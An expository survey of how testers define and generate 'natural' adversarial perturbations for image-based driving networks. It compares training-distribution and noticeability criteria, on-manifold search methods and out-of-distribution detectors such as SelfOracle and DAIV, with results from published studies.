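# Two Criteria for Natural Adversarial Perturbations to Image-Based Driving Models: Training Distribution and Human Noticeability

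## Driving networks, adversarial perturbations and the demand that they be natural

An image-based driving model is a neural network that turns camera images into steering, a planned path or a description of the scene that a vehicle uses to drive. Engineers test such networks by searching for adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the images or to objects along the road that make the output wrong. Many of these perturbations look like nothing a driver would meet, such as faint static over the whole frame or a billboard covered in a grid of coloured squares. Some testers now ask for "natural" perturbations. Some of them mean that the altered image should resemble the images in the network's training data, while others mean that people should be unlikely to notice the perturbation.

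### What the networks take in and put out

The simplest networks of this kind only steer. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes one of them, NVIDIA's DAVE-2. It takes the image from one forward-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. (The radius itself would become infinite on a straight road, while its inverse passes smoothly through zero.) The engineers recorded about 72 hours of people driving and trained the network to match the drivers' steering as closely as possible. They also added images shifted sideways or rotated, each labelled with the steering that would bring the car back into place within two seconds, because a network trained only on good driving does not learn to recover from mistakes. DAVE-2 is small and old, but researchers still run tests on it, and much of the evidence on perturbations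 comes from those tests.

Later networks produce more outputs. Meriel von Stein's dissertation proposal *Improving Robustness of DNN-Dependent ADS* (2024) describes supercombo, the network inside the commercial driver-assistance system OpenPilot. It outputs 6,472 numbers that describe lane lines, cars ahead, the vehicle's own path and the network's confidence.

Many current planners choose a path from a fixed set of candidates. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, examined four of them. Each takes in images from left, front and right cameras, stitched into a panorama, together with the vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. An encoder converts the panorama into a map of features as if seen from above. The planner then scores each candidate path against that map (16,384 of them in the largest version) and outputs the one with the highest score, without checking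 whether it is safe. To make the planner choose a dangerous path, a perturbation only has to raise the score of a bad candidate already in the set above that of a good one.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo also uses language. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the model takes in images from several cameras, the vehicle's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short chain of reasons for a driving decision. A second component then refines random noise, step by step, into values for acceleration and curvature, which determine the path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled the text prompt and found that changes in the written reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the path, so a tester who checks one learns little about the other.

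### Where a perturbation enters

In its standard form, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, set out for driving, the search for a perturbation is an optimisation problem. Take an image x whose correct output is y, and a network f. Find the change δ that does the following:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

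L measures how wrong the output is, and ε limits the size of the perturbation. For a network that labels objects, a wrong output is a false label. A steering network outputs an angle instead of a label, so the tester maximises the difference between the steering angles with and without the perturbation.

The strength of a perturbation is how reliably and how far it changes the network's output or the vehicle's path. Von Stein measures strength by the share of test runs in which the vehicle performs the manoeuvre the tester wanted, and by the vehicle's average distance in metres from the path it would otherwise have driven. A network's robustness is its ability to withstand small changes to its input.

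A perturbation can be applied to the pixels of the whole frame. Bouzidi and colleagues let each pixel value of the front camera change by at most 8/255 of its range. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision rose from about 1% to 38%, though the altered images look almost identical to the originals. The tester has to change the image after the camera takes it and before the network receives it, which neither a roadside attacker nor the weather can do. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, did this on small real cars, but they had to assume an attacker who had already broken into the vehicle's software.

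A perturbation can also enter the image as a simulated camera or weather effect. A program again alters the whole image, but only in ways that fog, glare, motion blur or a different lens might. Li, Liu and colleagues class these effects as "natural distribution shift" rather than attacks, because they can occur without anyone intending them. Manufacturers cause some of these shifts by changing what the network receives. Von Stein lists cases in which Waymo moved from a pinhole camera to a fisheye lens and Tesla from black-and-white to colour images. Such an effect becomes an adversarial perturbation when a tester searches for, say, the amount of blur that does the most damage.

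The remaining place to put a perturbation is the scene in front of the camera. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines onto their track, and the car steered by them without any change to its software. More often the perturbation is a patch, a picture confined to one surface such as a billboard or the back of a vehicle. The same picture has to work from every distance and angle as the car approaches, so designers optimise its average effect over random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. This requirement makes a patch weaker than pixel noise. When Bouzidi and colleagues pasted a patch digitally onto other vehicles in recorded scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%, about a third of the rate that pixel noise produced.

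In their control experiment, patches of random, unoptimised texture had "attack success rates" between 42% and 55% across the four planners. But collision rates changed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point for three of the planners and by less than one point for DiffusionDrive, so a change in a planner's output does not necessarily cause harm.

### From a wrong output to a wrong path

DAVE-2 processed 30 images a second, and each command changed the position from which the camera took the next image. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, while an open-loop, or offline, test compares the network's outputs on stored images. Bojarski and colleagues already had a rough closed-loop test. Their simulator shifted each frame of recorded video to match where the network's steering would have put the car, and counted a human intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from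 the centre of the lane.

The feedback loop can correct a bad output. As *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out, when a car begins to swerve into the opposite lane, its camera images soon show that it is off course, and the controller steers it back. Object-tracking software can also help. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered stop signs from earlier research, filmed them from the roadside at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often object detectors missed them. They then made a simulated car miss signs at the same rates. The best attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, yet none of the attacks made the car run the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, in ten runs for each setting. A car at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to stop, and between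 15 and 20 metres one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. This let the car's tracking software, which remembers objects from frame to frame, lock on to the sign before braking became urgent. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the braking distance and the tracker, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

The loop can also make errors worse. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested steering networks both offline and online and found that whenever the results disagreed, the offline result was more favourable. Errors too small to matter on any single image added up until the car left its lane. A follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), confirmed that offline tests missed many safety violations, but also found that large offline errors always led to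 severe violations. This seems to conflict with the harmless stop signs, most likely because the systems tested were different. A detector's mistakes pass through a tracker and a planner before they reach the wheels, while a steering network's mistakes reach them almost directly. Either way, a single frame is not enough to judge the strength of a perturbation.

A simulated car drifts a little even when nobody interferes with it, so closed-loop tests need to separate that drift from the effect of an attack. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation of an undisturbed run from that of the perturbed run, and count a success only if the average excess stays above a threshold over a stretch of consecutive steps. They perturbed text, but the same method would work for images. *AD²* (2026) found that perturbing only some of the frames was enough to degrade driving in the CARLA simulator,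 and describes closed-loop evaluation as "still rarely adopted" in research on attacks. Bouzidi and colleagues report collision rates from NAVSIM, a benchmark that is not closed-loop because it scores the planned path without generating new images from it.

Results from simulated driving may not hold on a real car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested DAVE-2 and two other driving networks on a 1:16-scale car and on its digital twin in a simulator. Image corruptions caused more frequent and more severe failures on the real car than in the simulator, but the real car was harder to fool with adversarial perturbations. The tests used a small car on a closed track with no traffic. If the pattern holds for full-sized cars, simulators overstate the danger of deliberate attacks and understate that of ordinary image corruptions.

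### Why testers want natural perturbations

Von Stein criticizes existing perturbations for being "easy to spot and dismantle" and for being unlikely to resemble the conditions a vehicle meets on the road. These two criticisms reflect the concerns of different testers.

A security tester wants to know which attacks would survive on a real road. If a billboard looks sabotaged, somebody may take it down before it does much damage. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) required that an attack "appear unsuspicious", as well as modify the physical environment, be simple to carry out and have a physical result such as a lane violation or a crash.

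A safety tester wants to know which failures would occur in service, rather than which ones an attacker could cause. Von Stein observes that real failures often arise from things like roadside signs, the flashing lights of an emergency vehicle or unusual lighting. A tester learns little about these failures from a network's weakness to static that no camera will ever record. Zhao and colleagues had made this argument earlier for classifiers.

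The two testers can accept quite different inputs. The security tester can accept an image that would never arise by chance, because the attacker will create it deliberately. A driving network also needs to cope with things everybody would notice, such as a lorry lying on its side across a motorway, so the safety tester doesn't need the input to be inconspicuous.

### Three sets of inputs and two criteria

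Von Stein defines X as the set of all possible sensor readings, which includes every combination of pixel values the camera could in principle deliver. Its subset X_IR contains the realistic inputs, which depend on the camera's properties and the environments engineers designed the vehicle for. X_train is the set of training images.

The simulated camera in von Stein's experiments produces images of 108 × 192 pixels. With the usual 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible images has about 150,000 digits, and nearly all of these images look like static. One of the networks in the experiments was trained on 145,521 images. Almost no new photograph of a road will exactly match one of those, so it would be unreasonable to require that a perturbed image belong to X_train itself. The requirement has to concern the probability distribution from which the training images came.

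The three sets are only roughly nested, because training sets can contain images that no camera would record. For example, the shifted views that Bojarski and colleagues made for DAVE-2 distorted cars, poles and trees. The boundaries of the sets can also change. Fitting a new lens changes which inputs are realistic but leaves the training images the same.

With these sets in hand, von Stein proposes two kinds of natural perturbation, one that uses only features found in X_train and one that may leave X_train but must stay within X_IR, and plans a separate method for generating each. The two criteria behind them are these:

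- **Training-distribution criterion:** a perturbation is natural if the perturbed input is one that the network's training data make probable.
- **Noticeability criterion:** a perturbation is natural if people in stated viewing conditions are unlikely to notice it as something out of place.

The second criterion does not quite match its set, X_IR. Von Stein describes the perturbations in X_IR as both realistic and natural "in terms of noticeability to humans", but the overturned lorry is realistic and anyone would notice it. A perturbation is realistic if the camera could plausibly record it. Whether a person would notice it depends on who is looking at the scene, from where and for how long, so the answer isn't fixed until someone specifies these conditions.

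### Other things called natural

Researchers also use "natural" in senses other than these two criteria. Some studies that von Stein reviews use it only for colour shifts and other camera effects. Other researchers call a patch natural if it looks like an ordinary picture on its own, even if it is conspicuous where it hangs.

The best-known use of "natural" involves no perturbation. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that fool image classifiers. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) writes the idea as a set, A = {x ∈ S : O(x) ≠ F(x)}, where S contains the realistic images that occur naturally, O(x) is the true label and F(x) is the classifier's label. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs, discarded those that a standard classifier got right,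 and picked clear ones from the rest by hand. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. On the finished collection of 7,500 images, a different classifier, DenseNet-121, scored around 2%, while the researchers put human accuracy at roughly 90%. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, attribute part of the difficulty to large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds, and raised accuracy to 53.95% with a model that first locates the object. Hendrycks and colleagues' selection method would be hard to apply to driving, because a driving image has no single correct steering angle to sort it by.

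These photographs are completely natural in the everyday sense, but as a collection they lie far from the classifiers' training data. Hendrycks and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images. The distance between their photographs and the ordinary test images was about 50, compared with about 1 between two ordinary sets.

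## Natural as lying within the training distribution

Under the training-distribution criterion, even a collection of real photographs can be unnatural. Researchers state the criterion in several ways, and a perturbation can meet one version but fail another.

### Four definitions of "in distribution"

Let p be the probability distribution that produced the training images, and let x be the perturbed image. Someone who describes x as in distribution could mean any of the following:

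- **Density:** p(x) ≥ τ. The distribution gives x a probability density of at least τ, a threshold the tester chooses.
- **Manifold:** min_z ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ r. Many researchers assume that pictures of roads lie on a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. G is a function that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a point on that surface. The image x must lie within a distance r of the nearest such point.
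- **Features:** Φ(x) ⊆ Φ(X_train). Φ(x) is the set of features, such as edges, letters or wheels, that some program finds in x. Each of them must also occur somewhere in the training images.
- **Context:** p(a | s) ≥ τ. The tester divides x into the altered part a and the rest of the scene s, and a must be probable given s.

Suppose a network's training images include many stop signs on posts and many billboards with ordinary advertisements, but no billboard that shows a stop sign. A tester copies a stop sign from one of the training images and prints it on a billboard.

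The image easily meets the features definition, which von Stein adopts for perturbations that stay within X_train, because the octagon, the letters and the billboard's frame all occur in the data. This result would change if the program counted larger units, such as "octagon on a post", as single features. The image fails the context definition because billboards in the data carry advertisements, and a traffic sign is very unlikely to appear on one.

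The density definition probably gives the same answer as the context definition, since p(x) = p(s) · p(a | s) and a tiny p(a | s) makes p(x) tiny. But the two can differ when the scene itself is rare. If the data contain almost no snow, an image of an ordinary stop sign in a snowstorm has a low density, even though the sign is probable given the scene.

Under the manifold definition, the answer depends on what G has learned. If G can put any picture on a billboard, some code z produces almost exactly this image and the distance is small. If G can only produce the kinds of advertisement in the data, the nearest image it can produce might be a billboard with a red advertisement, which is farther away. How often a scene occurs doesn't matter, because even one that occurs once in a million images can lie exactly on the surface.

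In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues carried out a very similar attack. They added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. According to Security Affairs, they also proposed a defence that examines a detected object's context, surface and reflected light. This is close to the context definition and suits the attack, because only the sign's location is wrong. The features definition looks too permissive for patches, since an attacker can build many harmful patches from familiar features.

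### The unit and the data

All four definitions leave open whether x is the patch or the whole frame. If the tester judges the patch alone, the stop sign passes on density, manifold and features, because the data contain plenty of stop signs. Judging the whole frame takes the surroundings into account, but they can outweigh the patch. In von Stein's simulated tests, the billboard covered about 400 pixels, or about 2% of the frame, when the car was roughly 28 to 30 metres away. Even a billboard covered in coloured squares would barely change a score averaged over the frame.

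A sequence of frames can be improbable even if each frame is probable on its own. At DAVE-2's rate of 30 images a second, a sign that lasts 125 milliseconds appears in about four frames, whereas a real sign grows steadily as the car approaches. But DAVE-2 takes in one frame at a time, so its training distribution contains no sequences to compare the flash with. For a planner that also takes in recent motion, the flash could fall outside the training distribution. Naturalness should probably be judged on whatever the network receives as one input, with a separate check on the sequence if the test is closed-loop.

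The answer also depends on how the engineers made the training set. Bojarski and colleagues added shifted views to DAVE-2's training set, so those views belong to its training distribution even though the cars in them are distorted. Von Stein trained a version of DAVE-2 entirely on images from the BeamNG driving simulator. For that network, rendered roads are in distribution and photographs of real roads very likely aren't, so a perturbation could meet the criterion and still produce an image unlike anything a real camera records.

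Adversarial training, a common defence in which engineers add perturbed images to the training set, makes the problem worse. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used half clean images and half perturbed ones. Under a literal reading of the criterion, pixel noise would then be natural for the resulting network. A tester can avoid this by defining p over only the original recordings, but p then no longer describes everything the network learned from. Either choice is defensible as long as the tester states it.

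### The argument for the criterion

The best-known case for the criterion comes from Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, who worked with classifiers of images and text. With one unstated step filled in, their argument runs as follows:

1. A search over pixel values produces images that the data distribution makes extremely improbable.
2. The inputs a model meets in deployment come from roughly the same distribution as its data. (This is the unstated step.)
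3. A deployed model is therefore unlikely to meet those images.
4. A failure on an input the model is unlikely to meet gives little insight into how it makes decisions.
5. Testers who want that insight should look for failures inside the distribution.

They use "insight" to mean knowing why the model's decision changed, what would prevent the change, and whether the model withstands ordinary variation when nobody is attacking it. They mention earlier work in which small lighting changes fooled driving networks, and argue that searching for pixel noise cannot reveal such failures.

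Their method needs two networks besides the classifier f. A generator G turns latent codes into images that resemble the training data, and an inverter I turns an image back into a code. They define a natural adversarial example x* for an image x as

x* = G(z*), where z* = argmin_z ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The program encodes x, then samples codes at random from a slowly widening neighbourhood around the encoding. It generates an image from each code, runs the classifier on it, and keeps the nearest code whose image changes the label. Zhao and colleagues describe their aim both as drawing from the data distribution and as finding the nearest instance on the manifold. The equation enforces only the second, because every candidate is an output of G but no term requires it to be probable.

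Later surveys describe the method using different criteria for "natural". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains "natural" as lying within the manifold of natural inputs, whereas *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the results as "more natural to human".

On handwritten digits, the method gave the kind of insight its designers wanted. When they dimmed the vertical stroke of a 5, LeNet, a small image classifier, read it as a 3. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people judged that 71% of the images that fooled LeNet looked handwritten. They also preferred the method's changes to gradient-based pixel noise 78% of the time. More accurate classifiers took larger changes in latent code to fool. The average change was 1.61 for LeNet, which was right on 98.71% of test digits, and 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy. Zhao and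 colleagues found the same trend across 80 other classifiers.

Moving along the manifold can also change the correct answer. In one 64 × 64 pixel outdoor image, Zhao and colleagues' program made a classifier label the Eiffel Tower a church by narrowing the tower and turning a woman into a building. They assume that small changes to the latent code preserve the true class, and acknowledge that large ones may not. A change in the correct answer would be harder to spot in driving. If a generator bends the road slightly, the correct steering angle changes too, so a different output from the network may not be an error.

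### Training data and deployment

The unstated step is the easiest to challenge. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) name autonomous driving as a field where training sets don't represent everything a model will encounter. Roads and cameras can change after engineers record the training data, and most of what the network then receives may be improbable under that data.

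Testers could replace p with the distribution of inputs in deployment, but nobody has samples from that before the vehicle is in service, and the criterion would become a requirement of realism. The training set is the best sample available. If engineers recorded it with the same camera and on the same kinds of road as in deployment, the vehicle can be expected to meet failures that lie inside the training distribution. This makes p a reasonable guide to some of the failures that will occur in service, though it gives no reason to ignore the rest.

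Scenes outside the training distribution may include the most dangerous ones. Von Stein lists rare events missing from the training set as one cause of failure, and cites a report on a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car as an example. A tester who uses the density definition deliberately excludes such scenes. The manifold and features definitions are slightly less restrictive, since familiar parts can form a new combination, but a generator that has only learned upright lorries is unlikely to produce one on its side.

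One defense of the criterion is that the two kinds of failure need different fixes. If a network fails on a scene that is probable under its training data, it has not learned what it could have from the data, so engineers should look at the training method or the architecture. If it fails on a scene missing from the data, they should record or simulate more such scenes. This distinction is useful, but it justifies the criterion only as one test among several. Von Stein in effect concedes this by proposing a second method for perturbations that may leave X_train.

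### What improbable inputs can reveal

Another objection is that a perturbation can be informative even if it is unlikely to occur. An engineer may load a bridge far beyond any expected traffic to find out where it is weak, and pixel noise might similarly reveal a network's weaknesses.

Stutz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They built a set of images whose manifold they knew exactly: the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. For each image x̃ with pixel noise, they found the nearest point on the manifold, π(x̃). This point was almost always the original image, so the distance ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖ was about equal to the size of the noise, and nearly all of the perturbation pointed away from the manifold.

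They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. Test error fell with more data, but pixel noise still fooled the networks about as often, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this weakness. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) reached a matching theoretical result for two-layer networks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. The more pixel dimensions an image has beyond those of its manifold, the more vulnerable the network is to changes that leave the manifold, although its accuracy on ordinary samples is unaffected.

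So improbable inputs do expose real weaknesses, which may be enough for a security tester. It is less clear whether those weaknesses carry over to other networks or to other changes. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that attacks designed on one network often fail on another because they drift off the data manifold and exploit quirks of the first network. It proposes pulling the perturbed image back towards the data during the search. In practice it does this with simple operations, such as resizing the image or reducing its bit depth, which are crude substitutes for a true projection onto the manifold.

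Dunn and colleagues tested whether resistance to pixel noise predicts resistance to meaningful changes. They altered the activations inside an image generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The generator's early layers control coarse properties such as an object's shape, and its late layers control fine ones such as texture. Their method fits the features definition better than the manifold one, because a change to an inner layer can produce an image that no latent code would. For each of the four classifiers they tested, they found changes that produced a false label of their choosing for over 80% of the starting images. In one image, darkening the sky and adding some lava and an outcrop of rock caused a classifier to label a volcano "goldfish".

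Two of the classifiers were ResNet50 networks adversarially trained against pixel noise. When only the late layers changed, fooling these two networks took changes with average magnitudes of 141 and 102, compared with 7.4 for an ordinary ResNet50. When only the early layers changed, it took 33 and 29, compared with 89 for the ordinary network. The networks trained against pixel noise were therefore more resistant to other fine changes too, but less resistant to coarse ones. These results suggest that Zhao and colleagues overgeneralized about what improbable failures can show, but were right to doubt that pixel noise reveals how a network handles ordinary variation.

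### Failures inside the distribution

The criterion would be of little use if a well-trained network hardly ever failed inside its training distribution. Stutz and colleagues looked for such failures with the same kind of optimisation that testers use for pixel noise, applied to the latent code:

maximise L(f(G(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

Here z is the code of the original image, ζ is the change to that code and η is the most that any one number in it may change. They counted a result only if y remained its most probable true label, which they tried to ensure by using a separate generator for each class. The search succeeded on all four of their image sets, though it was considerably harder than finding pixel noise. Its success rate fell as test error fell, unlike that of pixel noise. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors found by deliberate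 search.

On real images their manifold was only an approximation, and it got worse as the images became more complicated. For photographs of faces at 56 × 48 pixels, most of the supposed on-manifold examples were not very realistic. Even the small frames in von Stein's simulator have more than seven times as many pixels. *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) tries to keep its results plausible by moving an image along directions that correspond to recognisable attributes, but it too relies on a generator's approximation of the manifold. So does much of the on-manifold work that *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) surveys.

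In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) constructed the training distribution themselves. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories against a constant background. Ten numbers specified the camera's position, direction, rotation and field of view, and eleven specified each of the one to four lights. Because they drew these numbers uniformly from fixed ranges, any new image with numbers in those ranges was in distribution, and no generator or threshold was needed to decide this. Changing the camera or lights did not change the object, so the correct label stayed the same. The distribution was not realistic, however, because an upside-down object was as probable as an upright one.

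Their program, CMA-Search, starts from an image the network labels correctly. It samples small variations of the camera or lighting settings, renders them, and keeps those that most reduce the network's confidence in the correct label. It then samples again around the ones it kept, for up to 15 rounds or until the network mislabels an image. Each success rate is an average over ten repeats with 20 starting images.

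| Network | Accuracy on randomly drawn images | Success, camera changes | Success, lighting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

The changes were small. For ResNet18, failures differed from the starting image by an average of 1.83% of the camera's range, or 6.52% of the lighting range.

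These rates are less surprising given the networks' accuracies. ResNet18 got a quarter of randomly drawn images wrong, and Madan and colleagues found those errors scattered throughout the range of camera positions. A search that tries many neighbours of an image the network got right should therefore often find an error. The less accurate networks also tended to have higher rates, which fits Stutz and colleagues' conclusion.

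A second experiment used artificial data with two classes, each a box of points in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. The networks were much more accurate than in the first experiment, classifying over 99% of new points correctly. Yet the search found a failure inside the distribution near almost every starting point until the training set became very large. Robustness required almost a hundred times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20, and even ten million were not enough in 500. Adding 20,000 of the discovered failures to a training set of 100,000 in 100 dimensions made no difference. Madan and colleagues explain that in high dimensions most points lie close to a boundary between classes, so a network that misplaces the boundary slightly can have almost no test error and still have failures close to almost every point.

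They also used a program that generates new views from a single picture to apply the search to ImageNet photographs, and found more failures. They discarded blurry results and describe the rest as only approximately in distribution.

None of these networks drove a car, but the evidence makes it likely that driving networks also fail inside their training distributions, at least where they are not very accurate. The boundary explanation may fit some driving networks better than others. Madan and colleagues suggest that recasting recognition as smooth regression would reduce the number of boundaries, and therefore of failures. DAVE-2 already outputs a continuous steering value, whereas a planner that picks from a fixed set of paths has a boundary wherever its top-ranked path changes. If the explanation is right, a search within the training distribution should find sudden failures more often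 in the planner than in DAVE-2.

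## Measuring how far a perturbed image lies from the training data

Madan and colleagues could tell whether an image was in distribution because they had chosen the ranges of its camera and lighting settings. Nobody can write down such ranges for photographs of roads, so testers train an extra network, called an out-of-distribution detector, on the driving network's training images and use it to score how much a new image differs from them. The tester still has to decide what score is too high for a perturbation to count as natural.

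### Copying an image and measuring the error

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe two main detectors for checking test images, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress the training images and restore them. In its basic form, such a detector handles a new image x in four steps:

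1. The encoder converts x into a mean and a spread for each number in a latent code, and the program draws a code z from the bell curves these describe.
2. The decoder converts z into an image x′ of the same size as x.
3. The program computes the reconstruction error, e(x) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where i runs over all N pixel values.
4. If e(x) exceeds a threshold θ, the program reports x as out of distribution.

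Engineers train the encoder and decoder together to reduce the reconstruction error on the training images and to push the codes towards a standard normal distribution in every dimension, so that codes drawn at random from that distribution decode into plausible images.

The code is much shorter than the image. For example, one autoencoder described below compresses 40,000 pixels into 512 numbers. Because the code can't store every pixel, the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as where the horizon and the edges of the road usually are. An image that lacks these regularities should have a larger reconstruction error. This isn't guaranteed, because training never penalises the autoencoder for accurately reconstructing images unlike the training data.

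Reconstruction error, with the decoder as G, matches the manifold definition of "in distribution" more closely than it matches the other three. It can overstate the distance to the manifold because the encoder doesn't always find the code whose decoded image is nearest to x.

Von Stein considers pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error a problematic measure for driving because it doesn't reflect how the image affects the network that receives it. An error in the clouds adds as much to e(x) as an equal error on a lane line. Von Stein also notes that current encoders learn only to reproduce pixels and ignore related information such as the steering angle. He suggests that the VQ-VAE, a variant with a learned dictionary of codes, suits images paired with a continuous output.

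### Two ways to set the threshold

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, designed DAIV to filter the output of programs that generate test images. Its decoder outputs a mean and a spread for every pixel instead of a single reconstruction. The score is the probability that these means and spreads assign to the original image, so a low score suggests the image is out of distribution. The researchers call images that score above the threshold "valid", meaning in distribution, whether or not a person could label them.

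To set the threshold, DAIV needs a set of anomalous images with the same dimensions as the ordinary ones but unrelated content. The program scores both sets, tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

When a detector is meant to catch anomalies, its precision P is the share of rejected images that are anomalous, and its recall R is the share of anomalous images that it rejects. Dola and colleagues reached an F-measure of 0.99 for handwritten digits, using pictures of clothing as anomalies, and 0.94 for photographed digits, using a general collection of small photographs.

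A high F-measure shows that the detector can tell digits from pictures of trousers, which is much easier than judging a slightly altered digit. Dola and colleagues repeated the test with PixelCNN++, a model that computes a probability for the whole image, and again got an F-measure of 0.99 on handwritten digits. They then gave both detectors digits that a program called DLFuzz had altered with noise to fool four classifiers. The autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of the images made for three of the classifiers and under 1% of those made for the fourth. PixelCNN++ rejected all the images made for all four. The two detectors disagreed about more than half of the perturbed images for every classifier, despite having the same F-measure.

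It is also unclear which anomalous images a tester should use for driving. If the tester uses photographs of kitchens, the threshold will separate roads from kitchens, and a road with an odd billboard will probably pass. If the tester uses foggy roads, the detector may reject fog, but only because the tester decided beforehand that fog was anomalous.

SelfOracle, which Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) present in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, needs no anomalous images. It computes the reconstruction error of every training image and fits a Gamma distribution to the results. The reasoning is that if the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution:

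f(e) = (β^α / Γ(α)) · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe)

Here α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the program sets θ so that a fraction ε of the fitted distribution lies above it. For the images used with DAVE-2, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues found α = 15 and β = 392. The average error is α/β, or about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065, 1.7 times the average.

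This method lets the tester choose how often ordinary images cause an alarm, but it doesn't estimate how many foreign images will pass. DAIV accounts for both false alarms and missed foreign images, but only for the foreign images the tester chose.

A camera that records 15 frames a second produces 900 frames a minute, so a detector that checks each frame separately with a false-alarm rate of 1% will raise an average of 9 false alarms a minute. That would be intolerable in a moving car, where each alarm might hand control back to the driver. A tester who is filtering stored images, however, can simply discard 1% of the good ones.

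### SelfOracle on simulated roads

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator on DAVE-2 and two other steering networks, Epoch and Chauffeur. They trained the networks on images from three tracks in normal conditions, then ran each network on each track in those conditions and in seven altered ones: rain, snow, fog, a cycle of day and night, and that cycle combined with each kind of weather. This gave 72 runs of two laps each, at up to 30 miles an hour.

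A failure was a collision or a departure from the road. SelfOracle predicted a failure if it raised an alarm within a 30-frame window (about three seconds) that ended more than four seconds before the failure. It averaged the errors over several frames so that a single unusual frame would not trigger an alarm.

The researchers also tried other ways of computing the score. One was a simple autoencoder with a single hidden layer, and another was an LSTM, a network with a memory, which predicted each frame from the frames before it. For comparison they rebuilt DeepRoad, an earlier detector that measures distances between image features. The results for all three driving networks together were as follows, with false alarms given as shares of the 30-frame stretches that did not precede a failure:

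| Score | Failures predicted, ε = 5% | Failures predicted, ε = 1% | False alarms in altered conditions, ε = 5% | False alarms in normal conditions, ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77.0% | 55.9% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 72.4% | 59.7% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| LSTM | 9.8% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 32.7% | 20.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% figure with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the results give 77% only at the 5% setting. At that setting, the variational autoencoder's false alarms in normal conditions work out to roughly one a minute. At the 1% setting, they fell to 0.2% of stretches, or roughly one every 25 minutes, but the detector missed 44% of the failures.

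The LSTM did poorly because of its threshold. Its scores ranked dangerous stretches above safe ones slightly better than the variational autoencoder's did (0.329 against 0.320 on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold). A score can therefore be useful even when a threshold fitted to the training errors works badly.

At the 5% setting, only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms in altered conditions came before a failure. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues count the rest as false because they wanted to predict crashes. But heavy rain is outside the training distribution even if the car stays on the road, so a tester who judges naturalness by whether an image is in distribution might count many of those alarms as correct. The experiment doesn't measure how many were correct in this sense.

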